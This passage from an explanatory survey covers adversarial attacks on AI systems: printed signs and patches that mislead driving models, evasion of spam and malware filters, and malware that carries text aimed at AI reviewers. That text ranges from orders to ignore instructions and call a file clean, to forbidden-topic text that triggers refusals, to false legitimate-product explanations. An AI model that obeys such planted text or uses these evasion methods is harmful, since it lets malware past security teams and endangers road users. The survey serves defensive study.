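*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) presents a systematic way to design such signs. A language model proposes short phrases, tests them on the target model and uses the failures to propose better ones. A search program then tries combinations of phrase and colour, keeps those that work on the most images, and tests similar combinations to find better ones. The attacker needs to know roughly what instructions the driving model receives, but not how the model works inside.

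Burbano and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a proprietary model, and InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model that anyone can download. For driving, the models used a framework called DriveLM to answer questions about still images of street scenes that the researchers had not used to design the signs. The table gives the share of cases in which a model chose the command the attacker wanted.

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
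|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street scenes | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Small robotic vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Small robotic vehicle, sign beside the obstacle | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

InternVL often chose the wrong command even when no sign was present, so the attack raised that rate by only 18 percentage points in the street scenes. Burbano and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o was more vulnerable because it is better at reading text. If so, more capable models could be easier to fool unless they are also better at judging which signs to obey.

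For the robotic vehicle, the researchers put printed signs in a hallway and scored the commands the models gave in response to photographs from the vehicle's camera, so the figures count wrong commands, not collisions. In one case, GPT-4o's output noted that moving forward could cause a collision but still told the vehicle to proceed, because the sign suggested it was safe. With a simulated drone, the researchers tested a full sequence of actions. The drone landed on an unsafe roof in 92% of runs when the roof had a sign, and never without one.

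Burbano and colleagues did not test a production car. A source at a self-driving company told Ismail that no production car relies solely on a vision-language model to drive. Mobileye, which makes self-driving systems, said its cars wouldn't be vulnerable because they combine several AI models with separate safety rules. When deciding whether to brake, for example, its system takes a majority vote among camera, radar and LiDAR. It also gives less weight to a new sign that other cars haven't followed.

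A majority vote can stop a car from driving into a pedestrian, but it helps less if an attacker's sign sends the car down an empty one-way street. Ignoring unfamiliar signs is also risky, because the car could ignore a road worker's temporary sign. Burbano and colleagues object to filtering out all text for a similar reason, and add that a car on a public street can't check the identity of everyone who might need to direct it. They suggest training models to reject malicious commands, but did not test that or any other defence.

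### Harmless objects that freeze the planner

An attacker may be able to make a self-driving car stop needlessly without fooling any of its sensors. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for cases in which a car correctly detects ordinary objects that aren't in its way and still refuses to move. They excluded objects directly in front of the car, since stopping for those is correct.

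Researchers tested three planners from Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems. Their program moved simulated objects, always keeping them where a sensible driwould continue, and looked for arrangements that stopped the planner from continuing. It found nine flaws. Eight could keep the car from reaching its destination, seven of those by stopping it permanently, and the ninth caused an emergency stop.

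One flaw was in how Apollo checks whether a lane is clear. The software moves the lane's edges inward to keep a 0.4-metre gap from any stationary object on either side. If the remaining space is narrower than the car, which is 2.11 metres wide, the software treats the lane as blocked. Suppose a lane is 2.9 metres wide and there is a cardboard box just outside each edge. The software subtracts 0.8 metres, gets 2.1 metres and stops the car, although the lane is empty.

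Another flaw affected intersections with stop signs, where Apollo waits for vehicles and bicycles that arrived first. It counted bicycles up to 5 metres from the centre of a lane, including some parked off the road. In simulation, the car waited indefinitely for parked bicycles. Wan and colleagues also recorded sensor data from a real car, driven by a person for safety, as it passed a cardboard box and a trash can. When they fed the recordings to Autoware's planner, it planned a stop in every frame.

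Only one of the nine flaws looked like a simple programming mistake. The others came from deliberately cautious rules, so fixing them could make the car less safe. Halving Apollo's gap to 0.2 metres would leave 2.5 metres in the example, enough for the car to get through, but it would also bring the car closer to every real obstacle. Wan and colleagues suggest smaller gaps at lower speeds, or software that recognises suspicious arrangements of objects. Remote operators can sometimes help, but in one case with no known attacker, a Waymo robotaxi got stuck near traffic cones that weren't blocking the road, and remote assistance made the problem worse.

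### Sending a car to the wrong destination

An attacker who wants to rob or kidnap a passenger needs the car to keep driving normally, since a crash or sudden stop would draw attention. Sun and colleagues designed an attack called JackZebra for this purpose. The attacker drives in front of the victim's car with a screen on the back of their own.

They first prepare a set of patches, each designed to make the victim's driving model steer in a particular direction. During the attack, a rear-facing camera shows where the victim's car is, and a program calculates how it should steer:

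correction = −(a × offset) − (b × heading error)

The offset is how far the victim's car is to the right of the attacker's chosen route, the heading error is how far to the right it points, and a and b set the strength of the response. If the car drifts right, the correction is to the left, and the screen switches to the patch that comes closest to producing it. This feedback lets the attacker correct errors as they happen, which a patch on a stop sign can't do. At red lights and stop signs, the screen turns off so that the victim's car obeys them.

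In simulation, Sun and colleagues redirected each of two driving models to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes. Success fell as the routes got longer, from 25 of 26 attempts with one intersection to 20 of 26 with three. With one of the models, they compared the hijacked car with an unattacked car on the same routes. The hijacked car drove about as smoothly and ran no red lights, but it violated two of five stop signs because it stopped behind the attacker's car and then followed it through without stopping again.

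The main results apply to an attacker who has the victim's driving model or a very similar one. In a smaller test on four routes, patches designed for one version of a model also worked fairly well on two others, and the car covered at least 79% of the attacker's route each time. Heavy rain and glare from a low sun sometimes defeated the attack. The physical test used toy-sized cars indoors, with a phone as the screen. The patches steered the victim's car left and right, but the car had no destination of its own, so the test did not show that the attack could divert a car from its intended route.

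Sun and colleagues also tested a defence that smooths the parts of an image where brightness changes unusually sharply, as it tends to in patches. It cut successful hijackings from 13 to 9 out of 14. But in four of the five failed hijackings, the car had already covered 98% or 99% of the attacker's route, which may be close enough for a kidnapper. Sun and colleagues suggest that future defences compare the camera's view with maps, satellite positioning and motion sensors over a longer period. A separate program that compared the car's position with its planned route could detect the first missed turn, but it would have to distinguish an attack from an ordinary detour.

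## Whether vehicle attacks work on complete cars

According to a popular claim, a few pieces of tape on a stop sign can make a self-driving car crash. The Chinese video account 十八子金名 (2026) repeated it in July 2026 in *停车路牌贴胶带，AI误认限速标志加速冲过*, telling viewers that the car's AI mistakes the sign for a speed limit sign and accelerates past it.

Researchers have tested some of these attacks on production cars, in simulators and on small robots. Hiding a real sign from a car is much harder than early results suggested, but making a car detect a false sign may be easier.

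### Stickers against production cars

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, reported what they believed was the first successful attack of this kind on a commercial sign reader. They had no access to the car's model, so they altered speed-limit signs to fool their own classifiers. They displayed about 1,500 candidates on a television screen in front of a camera and kept about 100 that fooled a second classifier from more than 90% of viewing positions. They then picked a smaller set of these by hand and printed them at full size.

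On a test track, around 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and they did so on almost every lap. Some made the sign reader freeze for about a minute, which the researchers counted as a success. The 40% comes from tests of heavily screened signs on one car, so it is a poor estimate of how often an untested sign would fool an unknown car.

Wang, Xie and colleagues ran a much broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024). They chose the three published hiding attacks that had already transferred from one model to another in the physical world. None had public code, so they rebuilt all three and used two freely available detectors to design stickers for a stop sign and a 25 mph sign. They then drove four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years past the signs. They don't say which four, but the cars come from a list of five: the Tesla Model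 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits, for a total of five functions. The researchers paired each of three attacks with each of two detectors, which gave six stickers to try on each function. They tested each of the 30 combinations of sticker and function three times. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

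| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the four cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 (2018) | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB (2019) | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE (2022) | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| Overall | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30, or 6.67% |

The other 28 combinations had no effect in any run. The two that worked did so in all three runs, and both hid the stop sign from the same car, which Wang and colleagues call C2. C2 still read the altered speed-limit signs. FTE had the best previously reported results, including a success against an unnamed production car, but it failed against all four cars in this test.

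Wang and colleagues tested each combination only three times, always at 5 mph on a sunny rooftop car park. They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the US in 2023. That estimate includes every car the five brands sold, so it holds only if each brand's other models use much the same system.

### How cars remember signs

Wang and colleagues suspected that part of the difference came from a design they call spatial memorisation. Once the car has detected a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until it has driven past that position, however long that takes. Ordinary object tracking keeps an object for at most about three seconds after losing sight of it.

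Researchers parked each of four cars, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, and then hid the sign for up to a minute. When they drove past the place where the sign had been, three of the cars behaved in every trial as if it were still there.

This makes sense for driving, since a truck that briefly blocks a stop sign shouldn't cancel it. It also means that a sticker meant to hide a stop sign has to work at every moment when the car might detect the sign, because after one detection the car stores the sign and later successes don't help the attacker. An attacker who wants the car to detect a false sign benefits from this storage, because one detection may be enough.

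But memory can't explain all 28 failures. C1 had no memory, and every sticker still failed against it. Two stickers did work on C2, which had memory. The stickers probably failed against C1 because they didn't transfer to its model.

### The odds of hiding a sign and faking one

A simplified model shows how large the effect of memory can be. Suppose a car has n separate chances to detect a sign, and an attack fools it at each chance with probability p, independently of the others. A hiding attack must succeed every time, and an appearing attack must succeed at least once:

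hiding succeeds with probability p^n

appearing succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n

With 20 chances, a hiding attack with a 90% success rate per chance succeeds overall with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%. An appearing attack with only a 10% success rate per chance succeeds overall with probability 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%.

| Number of chances | Hiding attack, 90% per chance | Appearing attack, 10% per chance |
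|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 81% | 19% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 20 | 12% | 88% |

Twenty chances to memorise a sign is a lot for ordinary traffic. Wang and colleagues found that a car needs only one second with a sign in view to memorise it, and they assume a driver at normal speed has the sign in view for at least two to five seconds. A car at 5 mph takes 20 seconds to cover 45 metres, so their car-park test may have given the cars about twenty chances. The attacks might therefore do somewhat better at road speed.

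Assuming independence exaggerates the gap between hiding and appearing attacks. Two views of a sign taken a moment apart look similar, so a sticker that works in one will usually work in the next. If the outcomes were perfectly correlated, both attacks would succeed with probability p.

Wang and colleagues' own metrics are more realistic in one respect, because they allow an attack to work better at some distances than at others. They divide the approach into k distance bands and measure the success rate in each, f₁ to f_k. The number of chances is m = d / (v × t), where d is the distance from which the car can normally detect the sign, v is its speed, and t is the time it needs to memorise a sign. The two success rates are then:

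hiding = f₁^(m/k) × f₂^(m/k) × … × f_k^(m/k)

appearing = 1 − (1 − f₁)^(m/k) × (1 − f₂)^(m/k) × … × (1 − f_k)^(m/k)

For a sign visible from 30 metres, a speed of 30 mph and a memorising time of half a second, m is about 4.5. The uneven bands matter because earlier papers usually reported an average. Suppose an attack always works in the far half of the approach and never in the near half. Its average success rate is 50%, but a hiding attack with this pattern always fails and an appearing attack always succeeds.

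The three hiding attacks had much lower success rates under the metric, even when the attacker knew the model. RP2's average fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, FTE's from 47.5% to 5.2%, and SIB's from 87.1% to 45.1%. Against six models the attacker didn't know, the three attacks averaged 12.6%. SIB's appearing version scored 87.6% against the known model and 64.2% against the unknown ones. These rates are calculated from measurements on public models, and Wang and colleagues did not try appearing attacks on the four cars.

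They also left out altering attacks, the kind in the tape story. They point out that the outcome would depend on whether the car replaces an earlier reading of a sign with a later one. If it does, a correct reading at close range could undo the attack. Otherwise, the attacker needs to succeed when the car first sees the sign from far away.

### False signs on production cars

In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) have since tried appearing attacks on two production cars from leading brands. They used an image generator to make pictures that resemble graffiti or a logo but which a detector misidentifies as a traffic sign. They designed the pictures using a public detector and printed them as posters 60 centimetres square. Most runs used a false 5 km/h limit, and some used a false "Children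 Crossing" sign.

The researchers drove past each poster ten times, clearing the car's memory between runs, while someone in the back seat watched the dashboard. The false sign appeared in 97% of runs. This fits the memory model, although the newer attack was also stronger than earlier ones. To check that the pictures didn't simply look like ordinary signs, the researchers asked 121 people, and 21% saw a real sign in them.

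A sign that appears on the dashboard doesn't necessarily change how the car drives. Ma and colleagues tested the effect on driving in a simulator, where their false stop sign stopped the vehicle in all ten runs and three versions of older attacks never did. In an outdoor comparison, an older pattern worked only within about 15 metres, while the new one worked from 30 metres. A single detection isn't always enough, because it also has to come early enough for the car to react.

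### Hiding a stop sign from a simulated car

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Wang, Luo and colleagues tested whether hiding a stop sign from a car's detector makes the car break the law. They filmed printed signs on a real road from 45 metres to 4 metres away and measured how often each detector found them at each distance. They then deleted stop-sign detections in a driving simulator to match those rates. The simulated car had a tracker, a planner from the Apollo driving system and a speed controller from OpenPilot.

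The five attacks fooled the detectors in 5.2% to 71.2% of cases, but none made the car cross the stop line in any run at 25, 30 or 35 mph.

The tracker stopped the detector's error from spreading to the rest of the system. It starts following a sign after the detector finds it in several consecutive frames, and drops it only after the detector misses it in several more. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to brake. The detector still found one of the SIB signs in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away, so the tracker was following it in time for the car to brake.

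The researchers then redesigned the attacks around the car's braking distance. A sign's width in the image is s = F × L / D, where F is the focal length in pixels, L is the sign's real width and D is its distance. At constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign has a given size is proportional to 1/s², so a car records about four times as many frames with the sign 50 pixels wide as with the sign 100 pixels wide. Earlier attackers had given every size equal weight when designing their patches. The new design weighted each size by how often it appears and ignored distances too short for the car to stop.

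Violation rates rose from 0% to between 10% and 100% across the six combinations of attack and speed compared, an average increase of about 70 percentage points. Three combinations reached 100%. The one that reached 10% needed an extra adjustment to work at all.

The zero result for older attacks also depends on the settings. When Wang and colleagues varied the tracker and the braking strength at 35 mph, an untuned attack caused violations in 18% of runs on average, compared with 98% for the tuned version. They also tested printed T-shirts meant to hide pedestrians. An existing design led to collisions in about 47% of simulated runs, and a tuned design in about 82%.

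In these tests the attacker had knowledge of the detector that a real attacker using tape would not have. A violation meant crossing the stop line, not necessarily crashing.

### Stopping a car is easier than steering it

A planner or controller can also block an attack after the model has made its mistake. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three complete driving programs from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition held in a driving simulator. The programs, TCP, NEAT and Rails, use cameras but not LiDAR. The attacker knew each program's model but not its other software, and could place one fixed patch in the scene.

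Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three programs. The researchers first had to correct the patches for the simulator's lighting, because an uncorrected one had no effect on TCP.

The paper gives steering results for two programs, TCP and NEAT. Steering patches fooled the models in both but failed to steer the cars off course. On a straight road, the path from TCP's model pointed left toward the opposing lane, but the car kept going straight. TCP has a rule that compares the model's path with the next GPS target and steers toward the target if the two differ too much. When the researchers switched the rule off, the car left its lane.

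NEAT has a similar rule, but the attack still failed with the rule switched off. The patch weakened the model's right turn only slightly, and the controller that converts the path into steering commands still made the turn, probably because of how it smooths its input. Wong and colleagues calculated that the GPS rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible at at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

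A stronger attacker, who can change the patch as the victim's car moves, may get around such rules. Sun and colleagues used a screen on the car in front to show a changing patch, and hijacked two driving models, including TCP. Wong and colleagues' patch stayed the same. This comparison assumes that Sun and colleagues left TCP's rule in place.

Newer planners show the same difference between speed and direction. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested printed patches on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded driving scenes. With the patches, one planner chose a path with an unsafe time to collision 22.8% of the time, up from 4.9%. In a test on one recorded drive, the patches mostly caused frontal collisions and never sent a car off the road or the wrong way.

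Attackers may also be able to influence a car's speed without fooling a camera. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) simulated attacks using false versions of the radio messages that connected cars send each other, such as emergency braking warnings. In every attack case, a vehicle's software acted on a speed request from a false message, and some vehicles collided.

### Tests on physical vehicles

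Most tests of whole driving systems take place in simulators because real-world tests are expensive and dangerous, according to an abstract by Go Tsuruoka and co-authors for USENIX's *VehicleSec '25 Demo and Poster Session* (2025). They add that recent studies have found differences between simulated and physical results.

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) tested attacks on two small research vehicles, a JetRacer and a Yahboom X3, that follow a track with one camera. Each attack had ten trials, each with five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds of attack. The table shows the Yahboom results. Steering deviation is the average difference from normal steering, on the scale of the vehicle's steering command.

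| Attack | Where the attacker is | Steering deviation | Change in frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting the steering command | Inside the software | 0.72 | 0.3% |
| Altering each image by repeated calculation | Inside the software | 0.42 | 68.5% drop |
| Projecting false lane lines onto the track | Outside the vehicle | 0.27 | 4.0% |
| Delaying camera frames | Inside the software | Less than 0.1 | 75.4% drop |

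An attacker at the roadside can carry out only the projector attack. The others require the attacker to have already broken into the vehicle, and someone who can overwrite steering commands has little need to fool a model. Altering the images also slowed the vehicle's computer enough to work as a second attack.

The vehicles had some protection. Very large changes to the steering command triggered built-in limits in 1.8% of trials, and dropped frames triggered an emergency response in 2.1%. But the vehicles had no second sensor or special defences, and they moved at 1 to 2 metres per second. The trials therefore show how an error reaches the wheels of a vehicle with almost no safeguards.

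Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, used a full-size Audi Q8 running the Autoware driving system. They altered the 97 numbers that describe the car's motion, its lane and the objects around it, without attacking the cameras. Shifting each number by at most 0.05 moved the end of the predicted path by up to about 8 metres, while the error without an attack was under 0.08 metres. The predictions were not sent to the steering or brakes, so the experiment measures the planner's sensitivity and not the car's behaviour. To make these changes, an attacker would already need control of the car's perception software.

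### Weak on average, reliable when tuned

These results support the view that vehicle attacks are weaker than the original papers suggested, because most stickers failed on most cars, and trackers and GPS rules stopped attacks that had fooled an AI model. They also support the view that an attacker who tunes an attack to one model of car remains dangerous.

The low average means that one untested sticker on a sign is unlikely to fool a random passing car. It is less of an obstacle to an attacker targeting a particular model, who could rent the car, try stickers on private land and keep one that works. Morgulis and colleagues' screening shows that this kind of search can succeed without access to the car's software. The search would have been short for Wang and colleagues' C2, because two of the six stickers hid the stop sign every time. Wang and colleagues reported the weakness to the manufacturer,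 and a software update could stop a tuned sticker from working.

A tuned sticker could also affect passing traffic. If 2,000 cars a day pass a stop sign and 1% are a vulnerable model, the sticker hides the sign from 20 of them. But their drivers can still see the sign, so a crash would require a driver who relies on the display or a self-driving car that also misses the cross traffic. The three tests on production cars recorded the sign reader's output, and none showed a car driving through a stop sign, so the tape story goes well beyond the evidence for hiding attacks.

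False signs and stopping attacks are a more immediate concern. They worked on the displays of two production cars and on every simulated driving program that Wong and colleagues tried, and the attacker doesn't have to overcome the car's memory. The danger on a real road would depend on whether the car slows down automatically when it reads a false 5 km/h limit, and on how closely another car is following.

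## Getting malicious files, messages and posts past AI filters

Spammers, malware authors and propagandists need filters to miss their material. They have an advantage over someone who puts stickers on a road sign to fool an AI system, because they control the whole item that the filter examines and can make many versions before sending one. But the item must still do its job after it has been changed, so an advertisement must still mention the product and a virus must still run.

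### The cheapest disguise

The attacker's problem is to find the cheapest change that gets the item past the filter without spoiling it:

minimise c(x, x′), subject to s(x′) ≤ T and x′ ∈ V

- x is the original item and x′ is the changed version.
- c is what the change costs the attacker, such as extra work or lost sales.
- s is the filter's score and T is the threshold above which it blocks an item.
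- V is the set of versions that still do their malicious job.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) studies how spammers evade filters. It assumes that a spammer gains a certain amount from getting a message through, and disguises the message only if the cheapest disguise costs less than that.

Suppose a filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks anything that scores above 3. A spam message contains "pills" (3.0), "free" (2.0) and "order" (0.5), for a total of 5.5. The spammer has to lower the score by at least 2.5 and has these options:

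| Change | Lowers the score by | Cost to the spammer |
|---|---|---|
| Add "seminar" | 1.2 | 1 |
| Add "linguistics" | 0.9 | 1 |
| Add "regards" | 0.6 | 1 |
| Replace "free" with a synonym | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Remove "pills" | 3.0 | 10 |

Replacing "free" and adding "seminar" lowers the score by 3.0 at a cost of 2.5, and no lower-cost combination works. Adding all three innocent words would also get the message through, at a cost of 3. Removing "pills" alone is enough, but the message then no longer names the product.

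Naive Bayes, the standard spam filter when Dalvi and colleagues were writing, learns its weights by counting words. A word's weight is the natural logarithm of how many times more common it is in spam than in ordinary mail. A word found in 10% of spam and 1% of ordinary mail gets a weight of ln 10, or about 2.3. Words that are more common in ordinary mail get negative weights, which is why adding them helps the spammer.

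Dalvi and colleagues tested a spam filter on 481 spam messages and 2,412 ordinary ones from a linguistics mailing list. It missed 94 of the spam messages. It missed all 481 when a simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, and 408 when the spammer could only replace words with synonyms.

They then built a filter that allows for disguises. For each message that looks innocent, it works out which spam messages a spammer could have disguised as that message, and counts their probability as evidence of spam. Missed spam fell to 93 messages when the spammer added words and 164 when the spammer used synonyms, with no increase in false alarms. This is close to the best possible result, but the filter was given the spammer's exact costs and strategy, and the spammer didn't know that the filter had changed.

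Dalvi and colleagues also let both sides keep adapting, and the contest never settled. Once spammers had added an innocent word to enough spam, the retrained filter treated the word as suspicious, so they stopped using it. After the next retraining, the filter treated the word as innocent again, and the spammers went back to it.

### Finding a disguise by trial and error

Spammers rarely know a filter's weights. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) assumed that a spammer can only send messages to a test account and see which ones arrive.

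Lowd and Meek's method starts with a legitimate message that the filter accepts and treats it as a heavily altered version of the spam message. It undoes the changes one at a time, keeping each reversal only if the filter still accepts the result. It also tries replacing two changes with one, and stops when neither step helps any more. Lowd and Meek proved that if all word changes count equally, the final message has at most twice the minimum number of changes needed to get the spam past the filter.

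They tested the method on two types of filter they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. Depending on the filter and the spammer's word list, the typical disguise took 10 to 34 word changes, and more than half of the disguises needed at most 17% more changes than the minimum possible. The filters were fairly strict, blocking 10% of legitimate mail. But the method failed at the first step in 16.3% of runs against one filter and 27.6% against the other, because it couldn't find a single word that changed the verdict.

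The method used a median of between 9,000 and 261,000 test messages, which would take between two and a half hours and three days at one message a second. An email provider might notice an account receiving thousands of nearly identical messages. But Lowd and Meek designed the method to be easy to analyse, and expected that a spammer who knew something about email could manage with far fewer messages.

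### Banned posts and phishing pages

Someone writing a hateful or propagandist post can vary the wording a lot, as long as the audience still understands it. People can read through misspellings and slang, and spammers were already breaking up suspicious words with punctuation in 2004. A modern language model should be harder to fool with synonyms than a filter that counts words, because it considers context. But attackers can use the same kind of model to reword a post hundreds of times at almost no cost.

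An author who posts many versions of a banned message may need only one to get past the filter. If each version had an independent 5% chance of getting through, 45 versions would give the author about a 90% chance that at least one stays up. The real figure would probably be lower, because the versions resemble each other and a platform can suspend the account after a few failures or compare new posts with ones it has already removed. These measures make evasion harder, but they may come too late for propaganda about an election or a riot, which can have its effect within a day.

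A phishing page steals passwords by imitating a real login page, such as a bank's. Attackers can vary the page's code enormously without changing how it looks on screen, so a filter that only reads the code relies on features that are easy to change. A filter that compares the page's appearance with the bank's real page and then checks the web address is harder to evade, because a page that doesn't look like the bank's will fool fewer customers. Attackers can respond by showing the page only to likely victims, so that the filter never receives it.

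### Why a program is harder to disguise than a picture

An attacker can slightly change every pixel of a picture without ruining it, but changing a program's bytes in the same way would almost certainly break it. Malware authors who want to disguise an existing file therefore tend to add material the program never uses or change labels that don't affect how it runs.

Attackers face a second difficulty because most malware detectors don't examine the file directly. EMBER, an open detector that researchers often use as a test target, first turns each file into a list of features. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) explains that these include the file's size, the outside functions it uses, how often each byte value occurs and statistics about the text inside it. An attacker can calculate which feature values would look harmless, but there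 may be no working program with those values. Researchers call this the gap between the feature space and the problem space.

Suppose a detector becomes less suspicious of a file when at least 20% of it is readable text. A malicious program is 1,000 kB, of which 50 kB is text. The attacker can't delete the code, so the only way to reach 20% is to add 187.5 kB of text, for a total of 237.5 kB in a 1,187.5 kB file. This makes the file almost a fifth larger and changes its byte counts, and either change might make the detector more suspicious again.

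Disguising what a program does is riskier still. *Tarallo* (2025) describes an attack on detectors that monitor the sequence of requests a running program makes to the operating system. The attack adds harmless requests to that sequence. The researchers ran the original and altered malware five times each in an isolated test environment and found that the altered malware worked as before in 89% of cases. Some of the other 11% may reflect ordinary variation between runs rather than damage.

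### The Cylance bypass

In July 2019 the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber showed how to get most malware past CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus product built around a neural network. The researchers added text strings from a popular video game to the end of malicious files. According to SC Media, Cylance's programmers had put some of the game's files on a list of trusted programs, perhaps to prevent false alarms. The product then treated the game's strings, in any file, as far stronger evidence of safety than they were.

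Skylight's summary, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, reports that the method worked on all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 and close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) puts the reported rate at about 85%, while Cylance got 50% in its own tests and disputed Skylight's description of the method as a "universal bypass". Even at a 50% success rate, the method would have taken attackers little effort. Skylight had to study the product carefully to find the weakness, but anyone could then have reused the strings on malware they hadn't written and didn't understand.

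Cylance released a fix within three days. It added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when some features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, expected the fix to stop the known strings and make similar attacks harder. But because similar neural networks had failed in other fields, it thought attackers could almost certainly still fool the model by manipulating the remaining features. It knew of no public evidence, however, on whether the structure of files makes them harder to manipulate.

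### Tests on malware detectors since 2019

Košťál and Jureček used five automatic tools to disguise real Windows malware and kept the best version of each file. Their two collections evaded the malware detector EMBER at rates of 98.35% and 92.20%. The tools may explain only part of these rates. EMBER had caught 42.1% of the original files behind the first collection and 73.4% of those behind the second, and the researchers kept files that it had missed from the start. They also used a version of EMBER trained on files from 2018.

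Commercial antivirus software is often harder to evade, but evasion rates vary widely. The table gives the rates Košťál and Jureček report from tests by the developers of three of the tools.

| Tool | Open detectors | Commercial antivirus |
|---|---|---|
| AMG | 53.84% against EMBER | 2.31% on average |
| MAB-Malware | 74% to 97% | 32% to 48% |
| MalwareTotal | 98.67% against EMBER | 92.63% and 98.52% against two products |

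AMG learned which changes to make by testing them on EMBER, but this training didn't help against the commercial products. Random changes evaded 11.65% of those products' checks, about five times AMG's rate. An attacker who uses one detector as a stand-in for another could therefore waste a lot of effort. MalwareTotal's much higher rates show that at least two commercial products were vulnerable to this kind of attack, but not how common the weakness is.

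AI agents have since made it easier to write new malware instead of disguising an old file. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mutate to Bypass*, built a team of agents that plans an attack from published security research, writes a program, tests it against a live security product and revises it after each alert. It got past all seven commercial products they tried, with the highest success rates against Windows Defender (90%) and Trend Micro's antivirus (86.7%). Small models that anyone can download succeeded in 43% to 83% of attempts with access to the team's collected research, compared with 27% to 53% without it.

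These rates assume that the attacker already has an ordinary user's access to the victim's computer. An attempt counted as a success if the program finished running without being blocked or causing an alert that called for an immediate response, so some successes may have left a minor alert for an analyst to find. The products combine machine learning with fixed rules and other checks, and the overall rate doesn't show which of these failed, though that hardly matters to a company that relies on the product.

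Detectors' published success rates also need to be read with care. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, examined 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three methodological problems in each. A common mistake is to mix old and new malware in training, which lets the detector learn about attacks it is supposed to face for the first time. EMBER's successor, trained on more recent files, detects 94.48% of malware when allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless files. It does much worse on a set of 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on the scanning service VirusTotal initially missed.

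### Malware with text for AI reviewers

Many security teams now use a language model to explain what a suspicious file does. The model reads the whole file, including comments and other text that the computer ignores when it runs the program. A malware author can therefore write messages in that text aimed at the model without breaking the malware.

The first attempts to get past AI filters used direct instructions. In June 2025, Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) described unfinished malware containing text that instructed an AI reviewer to disregard its instructions and report that the file was clean. Check Point tested it on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored the text and continued the analysis.

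Later that year Koi Security found a package on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, with text meant to convince any AI model reading it that the code was legitimate. Instead, the text led Koi's scanner to flag the package. The Hacker News (2025) reported that people had downloaded the package 18,988 times since February 2024 and that it was still available. Neither fact shows that the text fooled a scanner, since a package can stay on npm for years without an AI model reviewing it.

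By June 2026, some malware authors were trying to make AI scanners refuse to review their code. Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, examined a version of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through software packages. This version began with text on a subject that AI companies' safety filters block. The malware gets through if the filter cuts off the model's answer and the scanning software treats a missing answer as a clean result.

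Cohen gave the same file to several models, and the trick worked on some. Claude's safety filter blocked the analysis however he submitted the file. Gemini's blocked it through the programming interface but not in the chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run version of Qwen all read the whole file and reported both the malware and the planted text. In the blocked cases, the model had often begun to describe the malicious code correctly before the filter erased its answer, so the failure came from the filter rather than from the model's ability to recognise malware.

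Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* covers a similar trick in the Hades campaign. The headline overstates the article, which says only that the text might stop cursory checks. An analysis quoted in Schneier's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. Ordinary detection rules and behaviour monitoring still work on such files, and the risk is mostly to systems that send a file to a language model first and accept its answer without checking it.

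SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes Mac malware, probably from a group aligned with North Korea, that contains 38 fake system messages about errors such as a full disk or an expired login. The messages are apparently meant to persuade an AI agent to abandon its analysis, but SentinelLABS doesn't report testing them on a model. None of VirusTotal's conventional scanners detected the file when SentinelLABS wrote about it. Those scanners look for known patterns in files, so their failure is little evidence of whether the messages work.

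### A false explanation works better than an order

The most effective version so far is a laboratory attack in *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026), which added text to malware that described it as part of a legitimate security product. Security software often monitors other programs and records activity on a computer, as spyware does, so the description gave the model an innocent explanation for the suspicious features still visible to it.

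The researchers began with 50 malicious Windows files and kept the 35 that Gemini 2.5 Pro identified as malicious. They also tested 40 malicious Linux files.

| Model | Windows files rated harmless | Windows files rated less than malicious | Linux files rated less than malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 of 35 | 31 of 35 | 18 of 40 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 of 35 | 25 of 35 | 1 of 40 |
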